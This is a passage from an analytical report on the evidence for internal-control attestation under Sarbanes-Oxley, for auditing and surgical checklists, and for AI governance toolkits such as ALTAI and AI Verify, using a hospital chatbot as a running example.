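Studies that start from restatements leave out every company that found a weakness in its controls and fixed it before it caused a restatement. These companies benefited most from checking their controls, so the studies may make the control reports look worse than they are.

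Suppose 100 companies have a serious weakness. Sixty report it. Fifty of those fix it before an error gets into the accounts, and the other ten restate their accounts. The remaining 40 don't report it, and 20 of them restate. A researcher who looks only at the 30 companies that restated will find that ten gave warning, a detection rate of 33 per cent, when the true rate is 60 per cent. With a 60 per cent detection rate and the same assumptions as before, a clean report would lower the chance of a weakness from 20 per cent to about 9 per cent.

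The bias could also run the other way. A company that misses a weakness may also miss the resulting error, and so never restate or enter the sample. Rice and Weber caution that their results may not apply to weaknesses that do not lead to restatements. To avoid both biases, researchers would have to test controls themselves at a random sample of companies and compare their findings with what each company had reported.

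## What attestation costs, and the charge of box-ticking

An attestation that misses many weaknesses could still be worth buying if it were cheap. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Scaling Back Auditor Testing of Fraud Safeguards* (2026) reports that corporate managers have long seen it as a costly hurdle to going public and staying public. The evidence consists of audit fees, surveys of companies, and testimony from people who pay for the work, do it or inspect it.

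### Why no invoice shows the cost

The same firm audits both the accounts and the controls, so much of its work supports both opinions. If the auditor spends a week testing how the company approves its sales contracts, there is no obvious way to divide that week between the two audits. Companies disclose a single total for audit fees, and GAO notes that auditors may not provide a separate figure for the attestation.

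Costs inside the company are just as hard to separate. Software that blocks unauthorised payments would be useful without the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and companies may not record the hours their staff spend finding documents for the auditor. Much of the internal cost also comes from management's own assessment, which companies exempt from attestation have to make too. GAO cites a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti in which internal compliance costs averaged about $700,000 at companies with one location and $1.6 million at those with ten or more. Some of that money probably went on answering auditors' requests, but a self-assessment done to a legal standard is clearly expensive by itself.

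To estimate the cost of attestation, researchers therefore have to work out what the same company would have paid without it.

### Estimates from audit fees

GAO found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 per cent, in the year a company lost its exemption, based on 98 companies that lost it between 2019 and 2023. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies pay their auditor to start testing early, and they rose by another $47,000 the year after. The one-year increase therefore leaves out part of the cost. It may also partly reflect growth, because companies often lose the exemption by growing, and larger companies pay more for any audit. After adjusting for revenue, using 96 of the companies, GAO found that fees were 19 per cent higher without the exemption. It warns against generalising from such a small sample.

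Attestation was much more expensive in the first years. One study that GAO cites found that, between 2004 and 2007, fees rose by more than 50 per cent in the year a company first needed an attestation, compared with about 8 per cent at companies that had needed one all along. Peter Iliev's 2010 study, which the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) cites, found that small companies that had to comply with Section 404 had significantly higher audit costs and lower stock returns than exempt companies of similar size. This comparison measures the cost of all of Section 404, however, not just attestation, because exempt companies did not yet have to assess their own controls. The 50 per cent premium that McCallen and colleagues found for 2004 to 2015 partly reflects the same early years.

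The SEC's proposal to widen the exemption reviews several other estimates. Chaplinsky, Hanley and Moon (2017) studied the costs of going public. Lewis and White (2023) surveyed a handful of biotechnology firms that had lost their exemption. In *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) compared small companies with and without an exemption.

| Estimate | Companies | What it counts | Cost per company |
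|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | Market value under $300 million | Audit fees | $73,165 a year |
| Chaplinsky, Hanley and Moon | Newly public | Audit fees | About $100,000 a year |
| GAO, 2025 | Lost the exemption, 2019–2023 | Audit fees | $219,000 in the first year |
| SEC, 2026 | Those it proposes to exempt | Staff time and outside professionals | $433,500 a year |
| SEC staff, 2009 | Public companies in general | Fees, consultants and staff time | $759,000 in the first year |
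| Lewis and White | Four to seven biotechnology firms | Fees, consultants and staff time | About $800,000 |

The estimates that include staff time are several times higher than those that count only fees. The SEC's figure for 2026 combines 375 hours of staff time, which cost $231,000 at the SEC's rate of $616 an hour, with $202,500 for outside professionals. The figure is less precise than it looks because both parts come from an estimate the SEC made in 2020, with the professional fees raised by half for inflation.

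Part of the cost is fixed, so it burdens small companies more. The SEC cites a 2007 study by Ivy Zhang of how share prices reacted when regulators postponed the requirement. Among the smallest companies, those that got a longer postponement gained 1.3 per cent in value relative to those that got a shorter one. For the median company in that group, worth $22 million, the gain was about $290,000, not far from GAO's later estimate of the first-year fee. Larger companies, with a median value of $509 million, showed no significant difference.

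### What companies say about the benefits

Surveys can cover benefits that fee data don't show. For its 2013 report, GAO surveyed 746 companies and received 195 valid responses. Respondents reported better controls and more reliable accounts, but also significant costs, particularly for small companies. They disagreed about whether the benefits were worth the money.

The response rate was only 25 per cent after weighting, so the results could be far off. If, for example, 60 per cent of respondents thought the attestation worthwhile, the true share could be anywhere from 15 per cent, if all nonrespondents disagreed, to 90 per cent, if they all agreed. GAO's stated margin of error, up to 15 percentage points either way, covers only sampling error. GAO also left out exempt companies that had never bought an attestation, and these presumably expected the least benefit from one.

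Answers may also depend on when researchers ask. Alexander, Bauguess and colleagues (2013), whose work the SEC cites, surveyed corporate insiders in 2008 and 2009. They found that costs fell steadily as companies gained experience with attestation and that insiders' view of the net benefit improved, though fewer insiders answered the net benefit question than other questions. In the SEC's own 2009 study, financial executives saw real benefits but thought the costs were larger. Executives may, however, give little weight to the benefits for investors.

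### A balance sheet of the exemption

Ge and colleagues tried to put a price on what investors lose. They set the fees that exempt companies saved from 2007 to 2014 against the harm from companies that wrongly called their controls effective:

| Item | Total | Basis of the estimate | Who gains or loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit fees saved | $388 million | Growth in fees at exempt and non-exempt companies | Shareholders of all exempt companies gain |
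| Lower operating performance | $719 million | Later earnings of suspected misreporters | Shareholders of the misreporters lose |
| Delayed fall in market value | $935 million | Later stock returns of suspected misreporters | Shareholders of the misreporters lose |

Ge and colleagues estimated the savings by comparing audit fee growth in the two groups from 2003 to 2014. Fees grew $73,165 a year more at small companies that needed an attestation. The securities law blog freewritings.law gives the sample as 5,302 exempt firms. Multiplying the two numbers gives $388 million, so the 5,302 must be annual observations, with many companies counted more than once.

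The cost estimate starts with the share of clean reports that were wrong. According to freewritings.law, about 9.3 per cent of exempt companies that declared their controls effective, with only management signing the report, had ineffective controls. Attestation by an auditor lowers this to 5.8 per cent, which removes a little over a third of the false reports. Both figures are lower than the 15 per cent implied by Rice and Weber's detection rate, but that calculation assumed that a fifth of all companies had a serious weakness.

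Ge and colleagues then found that the suspected misreporters had lower later earnings, which the researchers attribute to weaknesses that nobody fixed. This is plausible, since a retailer that can't count its stock will keep ordering the wrong goods. But incompetent managers could cause both bad controls and bad earnings, and an auditor cannot replace the managers.

The $935 million is mostly a transfer between investors, so adding it to the $719 million would overstate the harm. Suppose a share would be worth $9 if investors knew about the weakness, but it trades at $10 until they find out. Someone who buys it at $10 loses a dollar, and the seller gains one. The delay is unfair to the buyer and can direct money to the wrong companies.

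That leaves $719 million against $388 million, but the comparison could easily go the other way. The $388 million in savings includes only audit fees. If staff time and consultants add 85 per cent to the fee, the two sides are equal, and the SEC's estimate for 2026 implies that staff time alone more than doubles the outside cost. Attestation would also leave most of the misreporting in place, so if the $719 million covers all suspected misreporters, requiring attestation would have avoided only about $270 million of it. However, the comparison also omits some benefits of attestation. The SEC cites a 2009 study by Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues, which looked at companies that had reported weak controls and later received a clean opinion from their auditor. Around the time of that opinion, the annual return that investors demanded on the companies' shares fell by 1.5 percentage points.

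The distribution of the exemption's gains and losses is more certain than their totals. The exemption saves every exempt company a modest sum each year and imposes a large loss on the shareholders of a few. Someone with shares in hundreds of companies may gain overall, but someone whose savings are in one company cannot tell from its clean report whether its shareholders will bear such a loss.

### Did auditors test trivial controls?

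The PCAOB's first standard for auditing controls, adopted in 2004, required auditors to give an opinion on management's assessment as well as on the controls themselves. Companies complained that auditors made them document and test trivial controls. In 2007 the PCAOB replaced that standard with the current one, which tells auditors to start from the largest risks. According to GAO, the PCAOB meant the new standard to match the SEC's guidance for managers and to remove procedures it considered unnecessary.

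Suppose a manufacturer has $400 million of sales under long contracts and $3,000 in petty cash. If someone stole all the petty cash every month, the accounts would still be close to correct, so an auditor who starts from the largest risks can ignore it. The auditor has to spend the time on the contracts, where one manager's optimistic estimate could add millions to the year's profit.

Costs did fall, but the new standard may not be the main reason. GAO's 2013 report found that costs had declined for companies of all sizes since 2004, as one would expect once companies had documented their controls for the first time. In McCallen and colleagues' comparison, the extra cost of attestation did not shrink until 2009, and then only for two years.

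There is little sign that quality changed. Restatements became less common after 2007, but this also happened at companies exempt from the standard for control audits. Rice and Weber found that the share of restating companies that had given warning fell over time, which is disappointing if audits had become better aimed. However, if the abandoned procedures had been catching important errors, companies with an attestation should have started to do worse than similar companies without one, and McCallen and colleagues found no such gap. This weakly supports the view that some of the early work was box-ticking.

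### From 3,000 hours to 8,000

The complaints continued under the new standard. One audit committee member told GAO that auditors had spent 3,000 hours testing the company's controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, which raised the audit fee from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member said this was out of proportion to the company's growth and blamed the PCAOB's evolving requirements. Representatives of auditors and financial executives also told GAO that PCAOB inspectors had been finding more low-level issues and requiring more documentation. PCAOB officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007, that it had reduced the work required, and that they had inspected and applied it consistently.

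The work could grow without any change in the standard, because the standard leaves auditors to judge how much evidence is enough, and an auditor whom inspectors have just criticised will probably collect more next time. McCallen and colleagues linked the rise in costs in 2011 to closer inspections, which makes the member's explanation believable. But this is one company, and broader recent data show no such growth. Audit fees at GAO's 98 companies did not change significantly from 2019 to 2023, and Protiviti's surveys found that internal costs were fairly flat from 2016 to 2023.

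More hours could mean either more box-ticking or less. PCAOB inspectors criticise auditors who confirm that a manager reviewed something but don't ask how. To satisfy the inspectors, the auditor has to ask what the manager looked at, what seemed wrong and what happened next, and write down the answers. The finance director may see this as more paperwork, but the answers show how the review was done, which a signature on a log does not. If the hospital's pharmacist had to explain in writing why each of 100 chatbot answers was safe, the review would take far longer and be much harder to fake. But if the pharmacist pasted in the same explanation 100 times, the review could also become a ritual of the kind Michael Power describes.

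SEC staff noted only two cases in which management's assessment and the auditor's opinion disagreed, among all the companies in their data that had both. This too looks like rubber-stamping, but each side learns of the weaknesses the other finds before the report comes out. Management can therefore adopt the auditor's conclusion, and the published reports would then not show the auditor's influence.

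### Companies that admit the same weakness every year

If self-assessments without an auditor were empty exercises, nearly all of them would be clean. The SEC's figures show the opposite:

| Type of company | Reported ineffective controls, 2021–2024 average | Of those reporting them in 2024, share that had done so four years running |
|---|---|---|
| Non-accelerated filers (exempt) | 42% | 69% |
| Accelerated filers (mostly attested) | 16% | 30% |
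| Large accelerated filers (attested) | 5% | 11% |

Two in five companies exempt from auditor attestation told investors that their controls did not work. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that self-reports are uninformative, though the legal penalties for a false report may explain the admissions. The share is also far above the 8 per cent that KPMG found, presumably because KPMG's sample contained few of the smallest companies.

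Most of the exempt companies that admitted a problem in 2024 had admitted one every year since 2021. Their assessments were honest but apparently changed little. Some may have had no good way to fix the problem, since a firm with one bookkeeper cannot have a second one check the work. Companies with an attestation reported repeated failures much less often. Their auditors may have pushed them to fix problems, but these companies are also larger and can afford a second bookkeeper.

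### The SEC's 2026 proposal

The SEC's May 2026 proposal would leave about 81 per cent of companies outside the attestation requirement, through a $2 billion float threshold and a five-year exemption for new companies. Together, these companies account for about 6.5 per cent of the market's public float, according to the proposal. Perry, Walsh and Zepralka (2026), in *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations*, describe the proposal as part of SEC chair Paul Atkins's campaign to "make IPOs great again", that is, to persuade more companies to sell shares to the public.

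The SEC argues that attestation costs too much for smaller companies and that cheaper rules would encourage more of them to go public and stay public. It also points out that management would still assess the controls, and that the auditor of the accounts would still have to understand them and report any material weakness it found in writing to management and the audit committee. The newly exempt companies would be larger than those exempt today, with more analysts and journalists watching them. Any decline in their controls would probably be gradual, because auditors tested them recently.

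The SEC concedes that investors would probably lose some of the reliability that attestation provides, but its cost-benefit totals don't show how much. The estimated benefits of $1.87 billion a year cover the whole package, which also reduces what companies must disclose about matters such as executive pay. The 1,596 newly exempt companies would save about $690 million on attestation, at $433,500 each. The estimated costs of $73,920 cover only extra paperwork about unresolved comments from SEC staff. The SEC says it lacked the data to estimate many of the effects, so the total leaves out the harm from wrong accounts.

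Georgiev (2026) supports simpler categories but opposes the proposal in its current form. He objects to judging it by the 6.5 per cent, because doing so treats investors as if they owned the whole market, whereas existing law requires each company to inform its own shareholders. He also calls the evidence that lower compliance costs bring companies to the stock market "mixed at best". Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), which the SEC itself cites, found that regulatory costs explain only a small part of the fall in the number of public companies.

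The Center for Audit Quality (2026) also supports simplification but defends attestation and opposes the five-year exemption. Its members would lose work under the proposal, which is a reason to discount its view somewhat. The Center's advisory council of audit committee members, who sit on the boards of companies that pay for attestations, also thinks the exemption may go too far. PRI, an investor network, argues that the cost of misreporting plausibly exceeds the savings in fees. Americans for Financial Reform's *Letters to the Regulators* (2026) includes a letter from 49 investors, unions and public interest groups opposing the exemption.

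A narrower exemption is possible. The SEC calculated that keeping the $700 million line for large companies, while still exempting new ones, would leave 1,665 companies in the top category instead of 1,146. They would account for 95.2 per cent of public float instead of 93.5 per cent. The extra 519 attestations would cover only another 1.7 per cent of public float, though they would matter a lot to anyone with a large stake in one of those companies.

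The SEC took comments until 20 July 2026. At the end of October the rule was still a proposal, and the existing thresholds remained in force.

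## Controlled experiments on checklists

A longer checklist may make an auditor think harder about a client or stop thinking sooner. Company records can't show which, because there is no identical company whose auditor worked without the checklist. Experimenters can make that comparison by giving two groups of auditors the same written case and only one group a checklist.

### Auditors who underrated a fraud

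Audit firms use "red flags" questionnaires, which list warning signs of fraud such as heavy debt or a weak board. Karen Pincus tested one in 1989. Senior auditors, who often draft the first assessment of fraud risk, judged how likely fraud was at a company, some with the questionnaire and some without. According to Wood's *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, auditors who used the questionnaire rated the risk lower than those who did not when the case contained fraud, and there was no significant difference when it contained none.

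Hayes (2006) notes in *An Examination of the Factors That Influence an Auditor’s Decision* that the questionnaire users gathered warning signs more completely and more consistently than the others. They reached a worse conclusion despite better paperwork, which is a problem for an outsider who sees mainly the paperwork. Pincus suggested that the users might have considered fewer relevant facts, though this fits poorly with their more complete records. She also suggested that auditors without a questionnaire had concentrated on the bad signs, while the users weighed good, neutral and bad signs together.

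Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, found the same pattern in an experiment with 69 auditors, based on a real fraud from the SEC's enforcement files. Auditors given a standard risk checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than those without one. The experiment also tested a standard audit programme, which is a ready-made list of tests. Auditors given the programme designed weaker tests for fraud than those without it, measured against a benchmark that a panel of experts had approved, and were no more willing to consult a fraud specialist.

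A higher risk rating did not lead auditors to plan better tests, but it made them more willing to call in a specialist. The harm from underrating a risk may therefore be that auditors don't ask a specialist for help.

### How harmless answers can hide a serious one

One explanation for these results is dilution, the tendency of irrelevant information to weaken the effect of relevant information on a judgement. Wood argues that a list of red flags encourages auditors to compare the client with a picture of a typical fraudulent company. Anything that doesn't match the picture then seems reassuring, even if it has nothing to do with fraud.

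A long run of "no" answers could have a similar effect. Suppose one company in 100 commits fraud, and an auditor answers 19 questions about a client. Two answers are "yes", to warning signs that are four times and three times as common at fraudulent companies as at honest ones. The other 17 are "no", and each "no" is only 2 per cent less common at fraudulent companies. If the signs are independent, the chance of fraud is about 8 per cent, eight times the normal rate. An auditor who goes by general impression could underestimate that risk because 17 of the 19 answers are reassuring.

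Wood tested dilution by giving 140 senior auditors from the four biggest firms a case about a college textbook publisher. In the high-risk version, much of the managers' pay depended on aggressive sales goals, and four of the seven directors were executives from the chief executive's family. Some auditors also read facts with no bearing on fraud, such as that the company had dropped one of its 11 holidays. Some completed a questionnaire with 19 yes/no items. All then rated the likelihood of fraud from 0 (much lower than normal) to 9 (much higher).

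| Version of the case | Questionnaire? | Relevant facts only | Irrelevant facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Yes | 7.00 | 6.50 |
| High risk | No | 6.07 | 6.60 |
| Low risk | Yes | 5.58 | 4.82 |
| Low risk | No | 5.61 | 5.37 |

On average, the irrelevant facts lowered the questionnaire users' ratings by 0.63 points and raised the other auditors' ratings by 0.15. The evidence for a difference is fairly weak. Each group had only 15 to 20 auditors, and Wood's p-value of 0.04 comes from a one-sided test, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.08. Auditors without a questionnaire also showed no dilution, although earlier studies had found it in auditors like them.

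Some of the ratings also favor the questionnaire, which Wood does not stress. When auditors read only relevant facts, those with the questionnaire gave the high-risk publisher a higher rating than those without it, the opposite of Pincus's result. Questionnaire users also showed a larger gap between their ratings of the two versions of the publisher. With only relevant facts, the gap was 1.42 points for auditors with the questionnaire and 0.46 for those without it. With irrelevant facts added, the gaps were 1.68 and 1.23. An auditor's job is largely to tell risky clients from safe ones, and by that measure this questionnaire did no harm and may have helped.

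### When everything is present but the accounting is dubious

The auditing experiment closest to an AI toolkit used a checklist of process checks. van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker (2013), in *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments*, gave 55 auditors at a big firm in the Netherlands two cases in which a company's accounting was aggressive but broke no explicit rule. About half first checked whether the accounts disclosed each required item, using a checklist adapted from one in real use. The accounts disclosed every item that applied, which has no bearing on whether the accounting was reasonable.

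The checklist still changed the auditors' opinions. On an 11-point scale of acceptability, auditors who had completed it rated the accounting 6.22 on average in one case and 5.78 in the other, while those without it averaged 4.21 in both. The checklist made auditors more lenient, but because the cases were ambiguous by design, the experiment does not show that the more lenient ratings were wrong.

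The effect was larger when the instructions told auditors that management, rather than an independent committee, had hired them. The auditors working for management were the strictest group without a checklist and the most lenient with one. Van Rinsum and colleagues suggest that a satisfactory checklist gives people a justification for the answer their client would like. The hospital team that fills in a toolkit about its own chatbot also answers to managers, who may want it released.

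Even the factual answers were unreliable. The auditors were professionals checking a short extract for items that were there, yet on average they marked about two of the 14 items in the first case and almost three of the 11 in the second as not disclosed. Some may have ticked "No" where "N/A" was correct.

People can also manipulate a more mathematical aid to get the result they want. Hayes describes a 1990 experiment by Kachelmeier and Messier in which auditors had to use a formula to decide how many items of inventory to check. They first chose a number, then worked backwards to inputs that produced it. A team that sets its own acceptable limits for a chatbot's test scores could do the same.

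### Checklists that did better

Other experiments favour checklists. Van Rinsum and colleagues cite one by Bierstaker and Thibodeau (2006), in which auditors with a questionnaire about internal controls identified more weaknesses than auditors without one. In *The impact of groups and decision aid reliance on fraud risk assessment*, Alon and Dwyer (2010) found that groups with a list of fraud risk factors made better decisions, even though they relied on the list less.

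The type of task may explain part of the conflict. Someone looking for weaknesses in controls can take each item separately, and a list is a good reminder of where to look. Someone judging the risk of fraud has to combine many clues into one opinion, and an ordinary checklist doesn't help with that. *Effects Of A Decision Aid For The Assessment Of Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Tseng and Chang, 2006) suggests this is probably why Pincus's questionnaire failed. Tseng and Chang built a statistical model that weighted the risk factors in 45 fraudulent and 206 honest audit engagements in Taiwan, and it outperformed practising auditors. But auditors supplied the risk factors from past engagements, so hindsight may have made the model look better than it was.

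Eining et al. (1997), in *Reliance on Decision Aids*, compared several aids directly. Auditors who worked through the case with an expert system, a program that uses dialogue with the user, were best at telling levels of fraud risk apart. Those who received only a suggested rating from a statistical model came next, ahead of those with a checklist and those with no aid.

Boritz and Timoshenko (2014), in *On the Use of Checklists in Auditing*, argue that critics have mostly shown the faults of generic checklists whose answers a single auditor combines by judgement. They recommend tailoring the list to the client and the task, and using a formal rule to combine the answers. Most of AI Verify's items apply to every kind of system, and it has no rule for weighing one answer against another.

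Tailoring can also mean asking people to write the list themselves. *Auditors’ Responsibility for Fraud Detection* (Journal of Accountancy, 2003) reports research in which auditors who had to think of their own risk factors in response to open-ended questions outperformed those who looked only for the factors on a list.

### Surgical checklists

In medicine, researchers can count what happens to patients after a team uses a checklist. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, the team confirms the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and checks whether the patient has had antibiotics in the past hour.

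*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) followed 3,733 patients before eight hospitals in eight countries introduced a surgical safety checklist, and 3,955 after. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) studied 101 hospitals in the province, which had made the checklist compulsory. It compared more than 100,000 operations in the three months before each hospital adopted the checklist with a similar number in the three months after.

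Neither study was randomised, so other changes at the hospitals over the same period could have affected the results. Haugen and colleagues (2015) ran a stepped trial at two Norwegian hospitals, in which surgical specialties started using the checklist one after another in random order. At any given time, the researchers could compare specialties already using the checklist with those still waiting, which separates its effect from a general trend.

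| Study | Design | Complications, without and with checklist | Deaths, without and with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, eight countries | Before and after | 11.0%, 7.0% | 1.5%, 0.8% |
| Urbach and colleagues, Ontario | Before and after | 3.86%, 3.82% | 0.71%, 0.65% |
| Haugen and colleagues, Norway | Stepped, random order | 19.9%, 11.5% | 1.6%, 1.0% |

The studies counted complications differently, so comparisons are mainly useful within a row. The two changes in Ontario and the fall in deaths in Norway were not statistically significant. The Ontario figures are compatible with a fall of up to a fifth in the odds of death, but not with the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues found. The Norwegian trial is good evidence that the checklist can reduce complications, though it covered only two hospitals and the staff knew when they were using it.

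One proposed reason for the difference is how hospitals introduced the checklist. In the eight-country study, local leaders trained the teams and showed them where their existing practice fell short. In Ontario, the government required hospitals to adopt the checklist.

Teams may also have ticked the items without using the checklist properly. Ontario's hospitals reported nearly full compliance, but Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient safety expert, argued in an editorial published with the study that many teams had probably not used it as intended. If he was right, the hospitals' self-reports overstated how well teams used the checklist, which could help explain why outcomes barely changed.

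A checklist's effect also depends on how common the targeted errors were. Haynes and colleagues found that deaths fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent at the four sites in richer countries, a change that could have been due to chance. At the other four, deaths fell from 2.1 to 1.0 per cent. A reminder to give antibiotics prevents few infections at a hospital that already gives them on time. The Ontario study can't show how much each of these reasons contributed, because it used hospital records and did not observe the teams.

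### Experiments with AI practitioners

Experiments on AI documentation have mostly measured what people notice or write, not how the resulting systems behave. Karen Boyd (2021), in *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, gave 23 engineers a deliberately problematic data set and asked them to think aloud while using it. The eleven who also received a datasheet, a structured description of the data's contents and collection, mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. However, they were reading a datasheet that somebody else had completed honestly, which is easier than completing one about their own work.

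Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a more tailored aid, Farsight, with 42 people building prototypes on large language models. Farsight uses the instructions a person has written for the model to find news reports of related incidents and suggest possible uses, affected people and harms, which the person can edit. After using it, participants were better at identifying harms on their own. This fits the auditing evidence for tailored aids and open-ended questions, but spotting a possible harm in a session does not ensure that it will be prevented in a product.

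*Impact Assessment Card*, a 2025 experiment by Bogucka and colleagues, tested 235 readers, including AI developers, compliance experts and members of the public. They read either a full impact assessment report or a one-page card, then wrote an email supporting or opposing the proposed system. In all of these groups, people with the card finished sooner and wrote better emails. A short, clear template can therefore help outsiders use what an assessment contains, but it cannot help them with harms that the assessors missed.

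### Where a checklist can be expected to work

The surgical checklist suits its task because surgeons know the errors it targets, the same steps recur in every operation, and everyone in the room can see whether the team has done them. There is separate evidence that some of the steps, such as timely antibiotics, prevent harm.

Parts of running a chatbot meet most of these conditions. Before every update, the hospital can check that it has rerun its tests, that the logs are working, and that somebody on duty can switch the chatbot off. These are known steps that people forget, and a colleague can confirm each one.

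That confirmation is useful only if its wording is exact. Panko and Ordway (2008), in *Sarbanes-Oxley*, describe a poll of finance staff in which 16 per cent said their company tested nearly all the spreadsheets that mattered to its accounts. Most respondents used "testing" to mean looking the spreadsheet over, not checking it cell by cell. Likewise, "We tested the chatbot" could mean anything from ten casual questions to 10,000 graded ones.

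Unforeseen behaviour in a general-purpose model fails the first condition by definition. It also may not recur in the same form, because a chatbot can answer one wording of a question safely and another dangerously. And it is not always visible. A count reveals a missing surgical sponge, but a confident wrong answer about a child's dose looks much like a right one.

A checklist can still require a pharmacist to read a sample of real conversations every week, and a colleague can check that this happens. But the pharmacist then has to recognise a danger that no item describes. The auditors in Pincus's experiment and in Asare and Wright's had a similar task, combining scattered clues into a warning, and they did worse with a checklist than without one.

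## Studies of AI toolkits in use, and outside checks of self-reports

A one-hour exercise on a written case can't show whether a toolkit changes what a company builds. Researchers would have to follow real teams with and without the toolkit and compare their products, which they have hardly begun to do. Most of the evidence comes from small studies of AI toolkits in use. A few other cases, in which outsiders checked what organisations had said about themselves, come from cybersecurity, hiring and corporate promises.

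### Most studies test whether a tool is easy to use

Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, examined 37 publications on 27 tools, from fairness-testing software to workshop guides. They distinguish usability, or how easily people can use a tool, from effectiveness, or whether using it brings about the intended change. For example, a form for documenting a data set is usable if engineers can fill it in, and effective if fewer people later misuse the data. Only four of the 37 publications directly discussed effectiveness. Two of them studied it in a classroom and in a series of pilot workshops.

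In a typical evaluation, one person tried a tool alone on a public data set, such as 1994 US census records. Some researchers recruited students, and others colleagues at their own technology company. But an engineer who discovers at work that a model is unfair still has to persuade a manager to delay the release. One evaluation removed that obstacle by telling participants they were the team's decision-maker and giving them a colleague's analysis to read.

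Ease of use can conflict with a tool's purpose. Many of these tools are meant to make teams reconsider their habits, but the evaluations mostly checked how well the tools fitted into existing routines. Usability was also sometimes poor. In one evaluation, almost half the participants could not correctly interpret what a model did from the tool alone.

Berman and colleagues searched in late 2022 and chose the 27 tools for variety from 145 candidates, so their counts do not show what share of all tools have good evidence. They read only public documents. Companies may have better evaluations that they have not published, but those do not help customers.

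Later work has not filled the gap. Kim and colleagues cite a review in which about two-thirds of tools came without even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective. *Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis* (Kaye, 2025) compares how Canada, Chile and Singapore put such tools into practice. Kaye concludes that publishers should assess tools before release, but that some shortcomings may appear only in use.

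In a better study, a company with 40 product teams could give a toolkit to 20 of them, chosen at random. Six months later, testers who don't know which teams had the toolkit would measure how often each product gives a harmful answer. The toolkit might change halfway through, and staff might move between teams, but Berman and colleagues point out that education researchers run trials despite similar problems, such as pupils changing classes and teachers going on strike.

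### Trying out Europe's list

Most published trials of ALTAI, the European Commission's assessment list, are case studies in which people applied it to one project. Borg and colleagues (2021) applied it to a driver-assistance system they were still developing. They found most of the list applicable, but thought they could disregard parts of the sections on human agency and transparency. They also thought a supplier alone could not answer the questions about effects on society. They recommended removing repeated questions and writing versions for different industries and stages of development.

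This is useful feedback on ALTAI, and working through the list gave the team a plan for the rest of the project. But nobody built the same system without ALTAI, so the trial cannot show whether the list made the car safer.

Zhou and Chen (2025), in *E-LENS*, relay similar criticisms from other reviewers, who say that ALTAI has few recommendations a company can act on and no quantitative measures for some principles, including fairness. Zhou and Chen add that most of its questions call for a yes or no. A team that answers "no" learns that it has a gap, but not necessarily how to close it.

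### What interviewers heard

In January 2026, Kim and colleagues tried out a method for outside assessors. The assessor interviews everyone from the leaders who ordered the system to the people who use it, and collects data, code and test results. The assessor then grades both the process and the outcome at each stage of the work on a four-level scale from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading".

In the first of two pilots, the researchers interviewed four employees of a large company about a tool for tagging business documents. The company had already shut the tool down. One interviewee said managers had pushed for it because they wanted to show they were doing something with AI. There had been little evidence that it was technically feasible. The team had also not properly consulted the tool's future users and ended up, as a designer put it, "building something that no one was asking for".

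The second pilot covered a system that a public agency was still testing for allocating housing assistance. One of the seven interviewees, an intended user of the system, wanted to know how it affected people in need of housing but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the project, and some of their knowledge was lost when they left.

A form could have asked about each of these things. AI Verify, for example, has items on consulting stakeholders and on monitoring. But one person usually answers for the whole team, and a manager who attended a single meeting with users might tick "Yes" in good faith. Interviewing the users as well gives the assessor a second answer to compare with the team's. People may also have spoken freely because the researchers promised them anonymity and, in the first pilot, the project had already ended. A vendor in the middle of a sale has much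 more to lose by being candid.

The pilots tested only half of the method. The researchers collected no data, model results or documentation, so their findings about outcomes also came from interviews. They were testing their own framework, and the six outside experts who commented on it had seen only a ten-minute presentation. One expert thought the framework less applicable to general-purpose AI. Another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to such an assessment.

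### Singapore's testing pilot

Singapore took nearly the opposite approach in 2025 and tested products without checking anyone's process. According to IMDA, the Global AI Assurance Pilot paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI. The rules in AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* required the product to be in use or intended for release. The tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the product, and had to examine the whole application, not just its language model.

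The last rule matters because an application can fail even when its model works well. Suppose the hospital's chatbot looks up each medicine in the hospital's leaflets before it answers. If a leaflet is out of date, the model may summarise it accurately and still give a patient the wrong dose. The model's developer never saw the leaflet, so it could not have caught this error.

The pilot's organisers drew practical lessons about testing:

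- The risks worth testing depend on what the application is for.
- Suitable test data seldom exists, so somebody has to create it.
- Testers may need to examine the steps inside an application, since the final answer doesn't show which step went wrong.
- A language model can grade another model's answers, but people have to check its grading.

IMDA and the Foundation also said human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results, according to EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*.

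This makes a bare "Yes" to AI Verify's item on benchmarks and red-teaming less informative. A hospital could tick it after running standard exam questions that did not cover its leaflets. But the pilot did not compare completed checklists with test results, so it gives no count of faults that a checklist missed. Its participants volunteered and were probably more confident in their products than the average company. A successor programme began in July 2025, and OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes it as ongoing. If its participants filled in the AI Verify checklist before testing, Singapore could estimate the share of faults the checklist catches.

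### Faulty measures inside the toolkits

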